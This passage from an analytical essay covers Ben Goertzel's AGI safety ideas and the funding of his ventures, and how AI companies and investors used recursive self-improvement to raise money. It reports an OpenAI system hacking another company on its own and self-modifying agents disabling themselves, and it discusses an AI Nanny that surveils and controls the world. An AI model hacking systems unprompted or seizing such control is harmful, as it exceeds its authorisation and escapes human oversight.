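A fixed point isn't very reassuring unless nearby values move towards it. The number 1 is a fixed point of both squaring and taking square roots, but squaring 0.99 ten times gives about 0.00003, while repeatedly taking its square root brings it closer to 1. Goertzel expects compassion to resemble the square-root case, and talks of building an AGI inside a "basin" from which it will "converge to something nice". Yudkowsky's claim that human values are fragile is closer to the squaring case, in which being nearly right at the start isn't good enough.

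Goertzel said his argument works for systems well above human level, which could simulate the effects of a change before making it, but he can't prove that it works for an AGI that is only just human-level. This is a serious gap, because he thinks the most dangerous period is the one between human-level AGI and superintelligence.

Goertzel expects good engineering and a good upbringing to fill the gap, and says that raising a compassionate child is "not that hard". But children inherit a capacity for compassion, and he accepts that engineers would have to design one into an AGI. His own experimental agents, which can rewrite their code, sometimes misunderstand what he wants or disable themselves. His team now has them test changes on a copy first. These agents are too weak to be dangerous and didn't yet have the goal system he was planning, so their failures are little evidence of whether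 that system will work.

### The AI Nanny

Goertzel has also proposed a way to delay the singularity. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes an AGI about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would work to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and would block technologies that threatened its mission. Its design would strongly discourage it from changing its goals, becoming much more intelligent, or doing anything most people would oppose. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI. By then, people might have learned how to bring about a good singularity.

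Goertzel argued that nobody can halt technology, that small groups will be able to do more and more damage with it, and that a machine is much easier to make safe if it doesn't radically improve itself. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) presents an AI Nanny as an example of Chalmers's motivational defeaters, and allows for a version that prevents the singularity forever.

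Muehlhauser and Salamon objected that a safe Nanny would require solving most of the problems of friendly AI anyway, according to the LessWrong page *Nanny AI*. They seem largely right. The Nanny avoids having to keep goals stable through repeated self-improvement, but its builders would still have to specify those goals correctly for a machine that controls the world. Goertzel calls this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". His whole answer to what would happen if someone spotted a fatal flaw after the Nanny was running is "Oops", which suggests that the Nanny might not allow a second try either.

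Goertzel's defence of the Nanny is also hard to reconcile with his answer to Muehlhauser a few months later. In that defence, he wrote that an AI designed to pursue certain goals would have no reason to change them, which is close to what Muehlhauser said about the Mickey Mouse machine. Goertzel could reply that only stupid goals change, but he hasn't worked out what makes a goal stupid.

The Nanny fits his call for speed fairly well, even though it would delay superintelligence. People would have to build an AGI quickly to get one, and once it had ended disease and ageing, far fewer people would die during a 200-year wait. Goertzel admits he finds the idea odious and wants "the full-on Singularity yesterday". The Nanny fits much less well with his call for decentralisation, since it would require either cooperation between the most powerful governments or one group imposing it on everyone.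 Arguing for it also means conceding to Yudkowsky that nobody yet knows how to launch a superintelligence safely and that more time would help.

### What a year of delay costs

Goertzel's moral case for accelerating AGI is that people will also die if it is delayed. When commenters on his blog compared building an unproven AGI to committing the Holocaust, he answered that avoiding a beneficial AGI over speculative worries was "killing my grandma", because AGI could cure diseases and extend life.

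About 60 million people die each year, around 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose a good AGI would prevent all of those deaths. Counting only people alive now, a year's delay would then save more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. When Shapira asked for his probability of doom, Goertzel joked that it was π per cent. At that probability, removing the whole risk would justify only about four years of delay. If extinction were nearly certain, as Yudkowsky believes, removing the risk would justify more than a century.

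Goertzel adds that AGI could protect people from nuclear war, engineered diseases and other threats, which strengthens the case against delay. But if those threats had a 10% chance of killing everyone by 2100, they would raise the break-even point only from 0.75 to about 0.9 points a year. Counting future generations would favour delay, because extinction would prevent them from existing. Goertzel recognised something like this in 2015, when he wrote that getting AGI in 2030 instead of 2300 mattered a great deal to him but might make little difference to humanity.

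Goertzel says that speeding up the wrong projects could be disastrous. But when Shapira offered him an imaginary dial that would make every AI breakthrough arrive in half the time, he said he would turn it up, because "I think I can get there before these guys anyway". The dial would speed up everyone equally, so it wouldn't change who finished first. If Goertzel's team is ahead, it would also win at the present speed, and would have twice as long to study its early AGIs. If it is behind, the dial would hasten the arrival of the machines he says he fears, which companies and governments are building for profit and power.

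## How Goertzel has funded his AI projects

Goertzel needs outside funding to build AGI before the large companies do. Since 1998 he has raised money from Wall Street investors, corporate clients, charities, the Hong Kong government and thousands of cryptocurrency buyers. His pitch has changed little in that time. He says he has a design for a thinking machine and needs money to finish it, but none of the ventures funded this way has produced an AGI.

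### Webmind

In 1997 Goertzel and Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst, started the company that became Webmind. They wanted to create and sell the first truly intelligent computer program. Until it was ready, they planned to earn money from software that predicted financial markets by analyzing the news.

In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, Goertzel (2001) describes how they funded the project. Pazer's family supplied enough for the first few months. A Wall Street Journal column then brought in money from wealthy readers. A small Chicago venture-capital firm followed, as did Andy Siciliano, a former head of foreign exchange at the bank UBS, who became chief executive. Goertzel recalls that a partner at the Chicago firm told people they would either become incredibly rich or be able to say they had been in on "a really interesting swindle". He thought only a few of the early investors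 understood the project.

At its peak Webmind had 130 staff, 60 of them in Brazil. They built a search engine, a program that sorted documents into categories, and the market predictor, which was eventually used to run a small hedge fund. Few customers bought these products. The thinking machine itself, the AI Engine, always seemed nearly finished. In 1999 the team believed they were close to real intelligence, but then had to rewrite the core of the system from scratch. The version they completed in early 2001 had more than 750,000 lines of code and was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to start teaching it.

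By then Webmind was running out of money. An overseas media company pulled out of a multimillion-dollar investment while it was arranging to wire the money, and much of a replacement round also fell through. Webmind closed at the start of April 2001. It announced that bankruptcy was extremely likely, and in the same notice gave mid-2002 as the scheduled completion date for a system with "true human-level intelligence".

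Goertzel blamed bad luck and poor marketing more than the slow research, and wished he had raised five years of funding at the start. He was right that investors who need revenue within months are a bad match for research of unknown length. But he also called the machine three-quarters finished, which means little when nobody knows how much work remains. Some of the staff carried on as the Real AI Institute, convinced they had come "too close to the end goal to give up". In June, in *Cognitive Bioscience*, Goertzel asked readers of a futurist mailing list to each invest between $1,000 and $1 million in a successor firm.

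### Novamente and OpenCog

Novamente, which Goertzel founded in 2001, was funded mostly by consulting. According to a 2008 profile on Conscious-Robots, it had more than 20 staff, and its clients included the arms maker Northrop Grumman and the US Centers for Disease Control. Goertzel presented its research as a path to superhuman AGI. Its closest thing to a product, described in The Escapist, was software for virtual pets that learned from their owners, a first step in his plan to teach AI in virtual worlds. Consulting kept Novamente in business much longer than Webmind had lasted, but clients paid for their own projects rather than for AGI research.

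OpenCog, which began in 2008, was an open-source project with the stated goal of AI "at the human level and beyond". According to OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project*, Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute paid for one full-time engineer and one part-time developer from January 2008, and Novamente contributed staff. The institute later became the best-known opponent of building AGI. Google paid 11 students to work on OpenCog and a related biology project in the summer of 2008, according to Google Open Source Blog's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008).

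OpenCog later published a longer list of backers, which is reproduced on LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people and organisations. The list includes Hong Kong Polytechnic University, which provided support through government grants. One of these grants paid six programmers in 2013 and 2014 to work on OpenCog as part of a project on toy robots that could learn and bond with their owners. The list also includes the foundation of Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. The foundation gave Goertzel $100,000 for AGI research in 2001, according to Wikipedia, which cites The New York Times. Goertzel told the newspaper in 2019 that the reports about Epstein were "pretty disturbing" and went far beyond what he had thought.

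These sums were small compared with what Goertzel thought he needed. In a proposal from about 2013, which the archive Epstein Exposed has put online, he and his colleagues projected that 80 scientists and engineers could complete a human-level AGI in eight years for $80 million, or $125,000 per person per year. They added that hiring cheaper staff abroad could cut the cost by a factor of 3.4, to about $24 million.

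OpenCog produced a working software framework but nothing close to human-level AI. Hanson Robotics, a maker of lifelike robots, used it in trials of a robot meditation assistant. VentureBeat reported in 2017 that more than 50 companies were using OpenCog, including Huawei and Cisco, but didn't say what for.

### The December 2017 token sale

SingularityNET raised far more money in about a minute. Goertzel and the roboticist David Hanson planned it as an online marketplace where developers could charge for the use of their AI programs and those programs could buy services from one another. A customer would send in a problem, pay, and get an answer without needing to know which programs had worked on it. To fund the marketplace, they created a digital currency and sold it to the public in an initial coin offering. Such offerings were extremely fashionable. They raised roughly $3.5 billion in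 2017, according to finews.asia's *Swiss Firm Breaks Crypto Record*.

Buyers received tokens called AGI. Motley (2017), in *SingularityNET is launching an ICO to help fund their blockchain-based AI platform*, explained that holders could use them to buy AI services on the network and take part in its governance. A token was more like a voucher with voting rights than a share in a company. Buyers could profit only if customers later needed many tokens to pay for AI services, or if other people would pay more for the tokens anyway. At the time, SingularityNET had "not much more than a concept to offer", according to Invest In Blockchain.

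The founders created a billion tokens. They offered half for sale and kept 18% for themselves, according to *SingularityNET (AGI) ICO Analysis*. Another 20% went into a pool for rewards, 8% to the project's foundation and 4% to people who helped with the campaign. If the $36 million paid for all 500 million tokens on sale, the average price was 7.2 cents.

The speed of the sale is weaker evidence of demand than it seems, because SingularityNET had recruited and approved the buyers beforehand. It capped the sale at $36 million and required buyers to register. More than 20,000 people did, requesting $361 million of tokens in total, according to the company's press release, published by FinSMEs (2017). Identity and money-laundering checks cut the number to 5,000, and the company limited how much each could buy. When the sale opened on or about 22 December, thousands of approved buyers were waiting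 for about a tenth of the tokens originally requested. The company said these sold out in less than 60 seconds, while finews.asia reported 66 seconds.

The 5,000 buyers spent at most $7,200 each on average. The average may be lower, since Motley reported that the 500 million tokens included private sales, and the press release says only that the public sale brought the total to $36 million. The $361 million may also overstate demand, because people who expect rationing have a reason to ask for more than they want, and nobody had yet checked most of the registrants. finews.asia wrote that the extra demand would have made this the largest such sale as well as the fastest, ahead of Filecoin's $257 million, but it was comparing requests with money people had actually paid.

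Much of the publicity relied on Sophia, a humanoid robot from Hanson Robotics, where Goertzel was chief scientist. SingularityNET gave the robot the title "Chief Humanoid" and had it announce the sale at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. Sophia had already appeared on *The Tonight Show* and the cover of *ELLE*. Some journalists wrote about the robot as if it had a mind, and finews.asia wrote that it "believes she could do a better job" than Donald Trump. Sophia's stage appearances made the technology seem much more capable than it was. SingularityNET's own Marcello Mari acknowledged to VentureBeat that Sophia couldn't write a pitch or even conceive the problem, and that an AI able to decide what was best for its own brain might be 15 years away.

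The sale also invoked AGI more directly than through the token's name. The press release gave a coordinated AGI within the marketplace as a long-term goal, and Goertzel invited developers to contribute to an "emerging AGI global brain", much the same idea as Webmind's. He seems to have regarded the money mainly as research funding. In *SingularityNET’s Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI*, he wrote that he finally had "significant funding behind my AGI visions". But the plan VentureBeat described put 32% into business development (including 5% for social projects), 26% into network infrastructure and the rest into AI and internet-connected devices. That left about $15 million for AI and devices together, less than a fifth of the $80 million in the 2013 proposal and about two-thirds of the budget for the cheap version.

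### From AGI to ASI

The AGI token later became AGIX. In March 2024 SingularityNET joined two other cryptocurrency projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, in the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* explains that holders of AGIX and of Ocean's token could swap them at fixed rates for Fetch.ai's token, FET, which the alliance later rebranded as ASI. When Shapira remarked that the project had already gone from AGI to ASI, Goertzel answered that "hype goes faster than technology" and that it is easier to build a token called ASI than an actual ASI.

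Ocean left in October 2025, saying it needed control over its own token's finances. Fetch.ai's chief executive, Humayun Sheikh, accused Ocean of opaque and unauthorised transfers. According to Unchained, the analytics firm Bubblemaps found that Ocean had converted 661 million of its tokens into about 286 million FET and sent nearly 270 million of those, worth $120 million, to an exchange or a private dealer. Public transaction records can't establish whether the transfers broke an agreement.

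The September 2026 prices come from a theft. A cryptocurrency *bridge* moves tokens between blockchains, releasing or creating them when it receives a valid digital signature. According to Rekt, a site that investigates such thefts, an attacker got into SingularityNET's cloud systems and obtained valid signatures. Toon (2026) reports in *$2M stolen in triple attack on Fetch.ai, NuNet, and SingularityNET* that the attacker took 8.7 million real FET, which sold for about $1.2 million, or 14 cents each. The attacker also created 900 million counterfeit AGIX, almost as many as the billion SingularityNET had started with.

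Each AGIX converted into about 0.433 FET, so it is possible to work out what a token from the 2017 sale was worth later:

| Date | Converted to FET | Kept as AGIX |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 (average sale price) | 7.2 cents | 7.2 cents |
| October 2025 | about 19 cents | – |
| September 2026 | about 6 cents | 7.3 cents on paper |

Buyers who held for nearly nine years had therefore roughly got their money back, before inflation. Those who sold when the price was higher did well. The security firm PeckShield used the last figure to value the attacker's AGIX during the theft, but few people could have sold at that price. Johansen (2026), in *SingularityNET (AGIX) Hits 24-Hour Trading Volume of $121.83 Thousand*, valued all unconverted AGIX at $87 million a week before the theft, but only about $122,000 worth traded in a day. The attacker's AGIX was worth $14.4 million on paper, yet sales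 of all four kinds of counterfeit token brought in only about $420,000, and their prices collapsed.

The token price also affects the research. Goertzel told Shapira that SingularityNET pays developers with tokens it set aside at the original sale. A payment of 100,000 FET would have been worth about $44,000 at the October 2025 price but $14,000 in September 2026. This gives the project a strong reason to keep people excited about AGI, because enthusiasm among buyers helps to support the value of the tokens it pays developers.

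### Hyperon and OmegaClaw

SingularityNET's main technical project is Hyperon, the successor to OpenCog. Hyperon lets programs combine neural networks, which most AI companies rely on, with logical reasoning and with simulated evolution, which makes many variations of a program and keeps the best. All of these methods can share one store of symbolic knowledge. In June 2026 Goertzel said his team had spent three years making Hyperon run at large scale, that this now "basically works", and that they were beginning to rebuild two decades of earlier prototypes on top of it. He described Webmind's progress near the end of 2000 similarly, saying the engineering was basically done and the teaching was about to start. But outside programmers can inspect Hyperon's code, which few could do with Webmind's.

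OmegaClaw is the self-modifying agent whose misunderstandings and accidental shutdowns Goertzel described to Shapira. It connects an ordinary language model to the internet and to Hyperon's symbolic memory, using about 200 lines of code in MeTTa, the project's own programming language. The memory records what the agent did, why it did it and how it has changed itself, so the agent can resume work from the previous week. Goertzel wants to use it as a research assistant. He said it was the first practical system of his career to be more capable than he had expected.

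He gave no test scores to support this, saying that the improvement doesn't necessarily show up on benchmarks and that ChatGPT didn't lead them at first either. But he also said ChatGPT came second or third on many of them, a result other people could check. OmegaClaw depends on a language model that another company could supply, so the useful test is to compare the same model's performance with and without OmegaClaw. Srikanth and colleagues ran this kind of comparison for AIDE², their self-improving research agent. For OmegaClaw, the tasks would need to last days or weeks, because that is where a better memory should help.

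Goertzel doesn't think the present system is enough. He expects a breakthrough to require language models that keep learning as they work, and to build them his team is developing *predictive coding*, a different way of training neural networks. To pay for more staff and computing power, he is setting up OpenBGI, with a for-profit company and a non-profit meant to keep each other in check. One plan is to charge professionals perhaps $500 a month for an AI assistant and convert their payments into ASI tokens behind the scenes. The assistant would run largely on a new blockchain that he expected to launch around the end of 2026.

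### Who would control a decentralised AGI

Goertzel defends this way of raising money by arguing that it keeps AGI out of the hands of a few companies and governments. In 2017 he objected to "a few companies essentially owning AI" and predicted that human-level AI would come from them if nothing changed. Events since then have supported his warning, as a handful of companies now build the most capable models. He has also long expected AI agents to pay one another for services, an idea he says few people took seriously when SingularityNET started and many accept now. He wants volunteers to improve the code, as they did with the Linux operating system, and people to lend the spare computing power of their phones and laptops, rather than hoping to raise more money than OpenAI or Anthropic.

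The token sale also solved a problem that had contributed to Webmind's failure, because buyers of AGI tokens could not demand a finished product within six months or withdraw their funding just before payday. Goertzel could therefore work on Hyperon for years without a profitable business.

However, raising money from thousands of people doesn't put them in charge. The founders and foundation kept more than a quarter of the original tokens. Members needed a good reputation on the network to take part in governance, and they could raise one part of that reputation by buying more tokens. The 2026 theft suggests that control was also concentrated in practice, because one intruder could use the alliance's keys to create hundreds of millions of tokens. White reports in *Single attacker steals $2.25 million from three crypto projects* that the attacker also took almost $290,000 from a contract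 the companies used for payroll. Toon reported that most of the signing keys had still not changed afterwards. An AGI on a global network would need much better protection, or whoever stole the keys might control it.

The harsher criticism is that Goertzel's vision has been far more successful at selling tokens than at producing AI. The public evidence mostly supports this: in June 2026 the ASI token had a total market value of $541 million, while OmegaClaw was a prototype without published scores. The gap between funding and results is smaller than it looks, because part of that value belongs to Fetch.ai and researchers can't spend a token's market value. Large AI companies have also spent thousands of times as much as SingularityNET raised in 2017, so Goertzel's failure to match their results doesn't prove that his designs are wrong. But it does count against his cost forecasts, since he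 repeatedly told investors that a small team could complete them in a few years.

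## How other founders and investors have used the hypothesis to raise money

Goertzel's token sale raised $36 million. Others have raised thousands of times as much by telling donors or investors that an intelligence explosion is coming, or that their own company might start one. Some said they needed the money to make the explosion safe, and others said they needed it to get there first. Both pitches rely on multiplying a small chance by an enormous outcome.

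### The Singularity Institute's donors

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, when he still wanted superintelligence to arrive sooner. Within eight months he had begun to worry about safety, and the institute later asked for donations to work out how to build a friendly superintelligence. It told donors that an intelligence explosion would decide humanity's future and that hardly anyone was trying to make it go well, so even slightly improving the odds would be worth a great deal.

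The institute raised small sums at first. A drive that ended in February 2006 brought in $200,000, half of it from the investor Peter Thiel, who matched other people's donations. That May the institute helped hold the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell advised donors not to give to it. He thought that multiplying a tiny probability by an astronomical benefit could justify almost any donation, and that the institute hadn't shown its work would reduce the danger. He later changed his mind, at least in part. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he later led, gave the renamed institute $500,000 in 2016 and another $3.75 million in 2017.

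The summits, run by a charity that raised money to make AI safe, also helped one of the leading builders of AI get started. Few donors can have wanted this. Demis Hassabis, who was starting the AI company DeepMind, met Thiel through the 2010 summit, and Thiel's venture fund became one of DeepMind's first investors. Google bought the company in 2014.

### Why a small chance could justify a huge bet

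Investors make the same kind of calculation as the institute's donors, but they count profits instead of lives. Their key assumption is that the first company to automate AI research will gain a lasting lead, and the hypothesis gives a reason to expect this. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If both double their AI's abilities every year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If both have automated their research and double their AI's abilities every month, the same six months makes it 64 times as capable. The leader keeps this advantage only if the rival can't copy its methods and close the gap.

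Now suppose that investors put $50 billion into a company with a 5% chance of automating AI research first:

| What happens after someone is first | Worth if this company is first | Worth if it isn't | Average value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader keeps its lead | $5 trillion | nothing | $250 billion |
| Rivals soon catch up and prices fall | $500 billion | nothing | $25 billion |
| Rivals catch up, but all of them have paying customers | $500 billion | $40 billion | $63 billion |

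If the leader keeps its lead, the bet is worth five times its cost on average, even though it fails 19 times out of 20. If rivals catch up, most of the gains go to customers through competition, and the same bet loses half its money on average. If the losers get nothing, the winner has to keep at least a fifth of the $5 trillion for the investors to break even. The bet in the bottom row is also worth making, but mainly because the company has an ordinary business, so the bet hardly depends on an intelligence explosion.

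The companies' chances of being first can't add up to more than 100%. If ten of them each persuade investors that they have a 20% chance, at least some of those investors are overpaying. The calculation also leaves out the effects on everyone else. Investors can lose only the $50 billion, however much damage the AI does, so an excellent bet for them can be terrible for the world.

### Masayoshi Son and SoftBank

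Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, has used the hypothesis to raise money since at least 2017. At a telecoms conference in Barcelona that February, he said he expected the singularity within 30 years and was therefore "in a hurry" to gather cash and invest it. By May, his first Vision Fund had $93 billion, including $45 billion from Saudi Arabia. Son later said he had secured the Saudi money in a 45-minute meeting.

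Son was right that AI would become enormously important, but this didn't help him much in choosing investments. Much of the fund went into companies that had little to do with superintelligence, such as the taxi app Uber and the office-rental company WeWork. WeWork went bankrupt in 2023, after SoftBank and the fund had put more than $10 billion into it. The fund bought nearly 5% of NVIDIA but sold the stake in early 2019, long before demand for AI chips made NVIDIA one of the most valuable companies in the world.

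He made the pitch more explicit in October 2024, when he told investors in Riyadh that superintelligence would cost about $9 trillion and could earn profits of $4 trillion a year. At that rate, the companies that spent the money would recover it in a little over two years, provided the profits went to them.

Three months later, on 21 January 2025, Son joined Donald Trump and Sam Altman to announce Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, quote him as saying that AGI was coming "very, very soon", that superintelligence would follow, and that this was "the beginning of our golden age". The partners didn't have most of the money yet. In March, SoftBank agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI. In October it raised $5.8 billion towards its AI investments by selling the NVIDIA shares it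 had since bought back. By then the partners had announced enough sites to bring the planned spending above $400 billion. Those data centres can earn money from ordinary AI services even without an intelligence explosion, so Stargate depends less on the hypothesis than Son's speech did.

### OpenAI and the role of money after AGI

OpenAI began as a charity. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investment, and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money. A cap that high means little unless someone thinks the company could exceed it. OpenAI advised investors to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play once AGI existed. In May 2019, Altman told an audience that OpenAI had no idea how it would make a profit, and planned to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn a return.

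Microsoft invested $1 billion two months later and about $13 billion in all. By October 2025 its stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion. The gain came from ChatGPT's success and investors' demand for a share of it, not from a business plan devised by an AGI.

According to a leaked agreement that Hanna and Bender cite, the two companies defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. A very popular product could meet that definition without being anywhere near human-level, and strong competition could keep a brilliant machine from meeting it. In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any announcement that OpenAI had reached AGI.

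OpenAI also dropped the limit on returns. In a letter to staff in May 2025, Altman explained that the limit had made sense when it looked as if there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world of "many great AGI companies". That weakens the case for betting on a small chance of being first, which depends on there being one dominant company. Yet OpenAI was asking for far more money by 2025 than it had in 2019. It also had hundreds of millions of users by then, so it needed the argument less.

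### Anthropic's pitch, from 2023 to the share sale

Anthropic made the clearest statement of the winner-takes-most argument in a pitch document it showed investors in early 2023, which the news site TechCrunch obtained. The company hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years. It predicted that AI would begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Anthropic raised $450 million in May 2023.

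Part of that prediction can now be checked. The document said "companies", and a small group of them has stayed at the front, though no single company has pulled away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic itself struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026. Even if the group stays ahead of newcomers, its members could compete away most of their profits if they keep overtaking one another.

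In 2026 Anthropic issued its strongest public warnings about self-improving AI while it was raising its largest sums. In May its co-founder Jack Clark gave a more than 60% chance that an AI would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A $65 billion funding round then valued the company at about $965 billion, according to SmarterX, an AI education company. On 1 June Anthropic confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a public share offering. Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*, which said that full self-improvement might make it harder for humans to keep control of AI. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was also urging an industry-wide pause.

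The timing made some researchers suspicious. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, who wrote that the big AI companies were all jumping on the "hype train" of recursive self-improvement. The timing is only weak evidence about Anthropic's motives, since the company had issued similar warnings for years and had been raising money for most of that time.

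In the prospectus it published on 26 October, Anthropic promised an "age of miracles" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*) but also said that AI might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The risks it listed included recursive self-improvement, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, called these perhaps the wildest disclosures ever made by a company about to go public. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thought Anthropic was playing the danger down to sound like a normal company. American companies list risks partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue, so the warnings are poor evidence that Anthropic either believed them or was using them to attract investors.

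Mowshowitz says the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that builds its own successors, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. This is his interpretation of a very long document. If he is right, Anthropic is asking investors to fund an attempt to make the hypothesis come true.

Anthropic filed an amended version on 2 November. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, it had third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, an operating loss of $567 million, and $895.4 billion in commitments to buy compute. At that quarter's rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. But they stretch over many years, and revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year, so they are less reckless than that ratio suggests. If revenue tripled and then stopped growing, they would equal a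 little over four years of revenue. Anthropic therefore needs a lot more growth, but that growth doesn't obviously depend on an intelligence explosion.

Investors had little way to judge how close the loop was to closing. On 5 November, METR had published a report, commissioned by Anthropic, assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), METR said that Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence because it might help competitors. That is a reasonable commercial motive, but it meant that people buying the shares could not see the best evidence for the claim.

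On 19 November, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion in the largest initial public offering ever, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. The buyers got little control over the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can appoint most of the board.

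### Start-ups with superintelligence as the product

Anthropic has customers, but some newer companies have raised billions of dollars with almost none. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. In April 2025 it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. If it fails, its investors will have no other business to limit their losses, though they may recover some money because other companies will pay for its staff. Meta tried to buy the start-up that year, and when Sutskever refused, it hired his co-founder and chief executive, Daniel Gross.

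Jeff Dean, who spent more than two decades at Google, launched Discovery Loop in August 2026. On 2 December the company announced a first funding round of $1.2 billion, about $28 million for each of its 43 founding staff. EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) reports the company's claim that it has already run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops. In the published experiments on self-improving agents, the gains usually shrank from round to round, so investors would learn more from comparing what the first thousand and last thousand loops achieved than from the number of attempts.

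Richard Socher's start-up, Recursive, is worth $4.65 billion and is teaching AI to build itself (Lichtenberg, 2026). Unlike Anthropic's leaders, Socher makes light of the danger, dismissing "very creative sci-fi scenarios" that people now present as research. His success in raising money suggests that investors will fund self-improving AI without being warned of its dangers, which counts against the idea that AI companies need to frighten people to sell it.

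All of this money went in during 2025 and 2026, too recently for anyone to know whether the start-ups will produce what they promised.

### Altman asks for limits

In a podcast released on 6 December 2026, Altman said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" and called for limits on recursive self-improvement. His contrary claim in July came days after OpenAI's technology hacked another company on its own, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). The podcast belongs to the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI is expected to sell shares to the public in 2027, so investors were a natural audience.

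Altman predicted nanobots, space elevators and an end to the common cold. But according to Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' is near*, he was not very confident that OpenAI could "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) without something going wrong for people. He therefore wanted to limit how fast and how far self-improvement could go, so that people could still understand AI and make good predictions about it. He called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" and said this conclusion had been hard to accept. He didn't think the limits had to be permanent, because he expected people to become smarter too.

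Reports differ on who would set the limits. Sanders describes this as a job for governments, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, describes an agreement between the AI companies. For investors, a limit on every company would make being first less valuable, because the leader couldn't use its head start to pull away. It could also protect the present leaders from newcomers, especially if those leaders wrote the rules. Altman proposed no figures and no way of enforcing a limit, so it is too early to say which effect would be larger.

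He also called AI "massively deflationary" and thought people could become much better off even if GDP fell. If he is right, most of the gains will reach customers as lower prices. That would be very good for the public, but it resembles the middle row of the table, where the bet loses money.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

The day before Anthropic's share sale, the Center for AI Safety and a group of prominent supporters published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They say the company warns that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control, yet "races to build ...". They also say it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, has weakened its safety pledges, and has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests.

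More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The signers include Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone; George Hotz, who doubts that a hard takeoff is possible; and Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, who wants AI development to go faster. So a signature isn't evidence that someone believes in an intelligence explosion. Some signers also run AI companies and might benefit if Anthropic's reputation suffered.

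The contradiction they describe is real but not necessarily hypocritical. A company can sincerely believe that a race is dangerous and that dropping out would only let someone worse take the lead. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says it will slow down only if the whole industry does. But every competitor can use the same defence. A company also gives up nothing by offering to stop when everyone else does, so readers can't tell from the offer whether it wants a pause or expects never to have to keep its word.

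Selling shares makes the position harder to maintain. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic admits its models' abilities may advance faster than it can develop safety measures. The founders' votes give them some protection if shareholders object to a pause. But the founders also signed contracts for $895 billion in commitments, which would still fall due during a pause.

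### Critics who see a sales pitch

Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, argue more broadly that "AGI" is a vague term whose definition changes to suit whoever is raising money. They say it helps executives collect billions in private investment and public spending while avoiding responsibility for what their products do now. For example, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said people shouldn't worry about the emissions from AI because AGI would solve climate change. Hanna and Bender also connect promises of AGI to a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban that July.

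*The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, traces the idea to its origins. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, singularitarianism, longtermism and cosmism, about which Goertzel wrote a manifesto. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements inherited assumptions from twentieth-century eugenics about which kinds of people are superior, and passed them on to the companies now building AGI. They say that these companies use talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability while their systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power. They also want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because engineers can test those, whereas nobody can write a safety test for a machine that is supposed to do everything.

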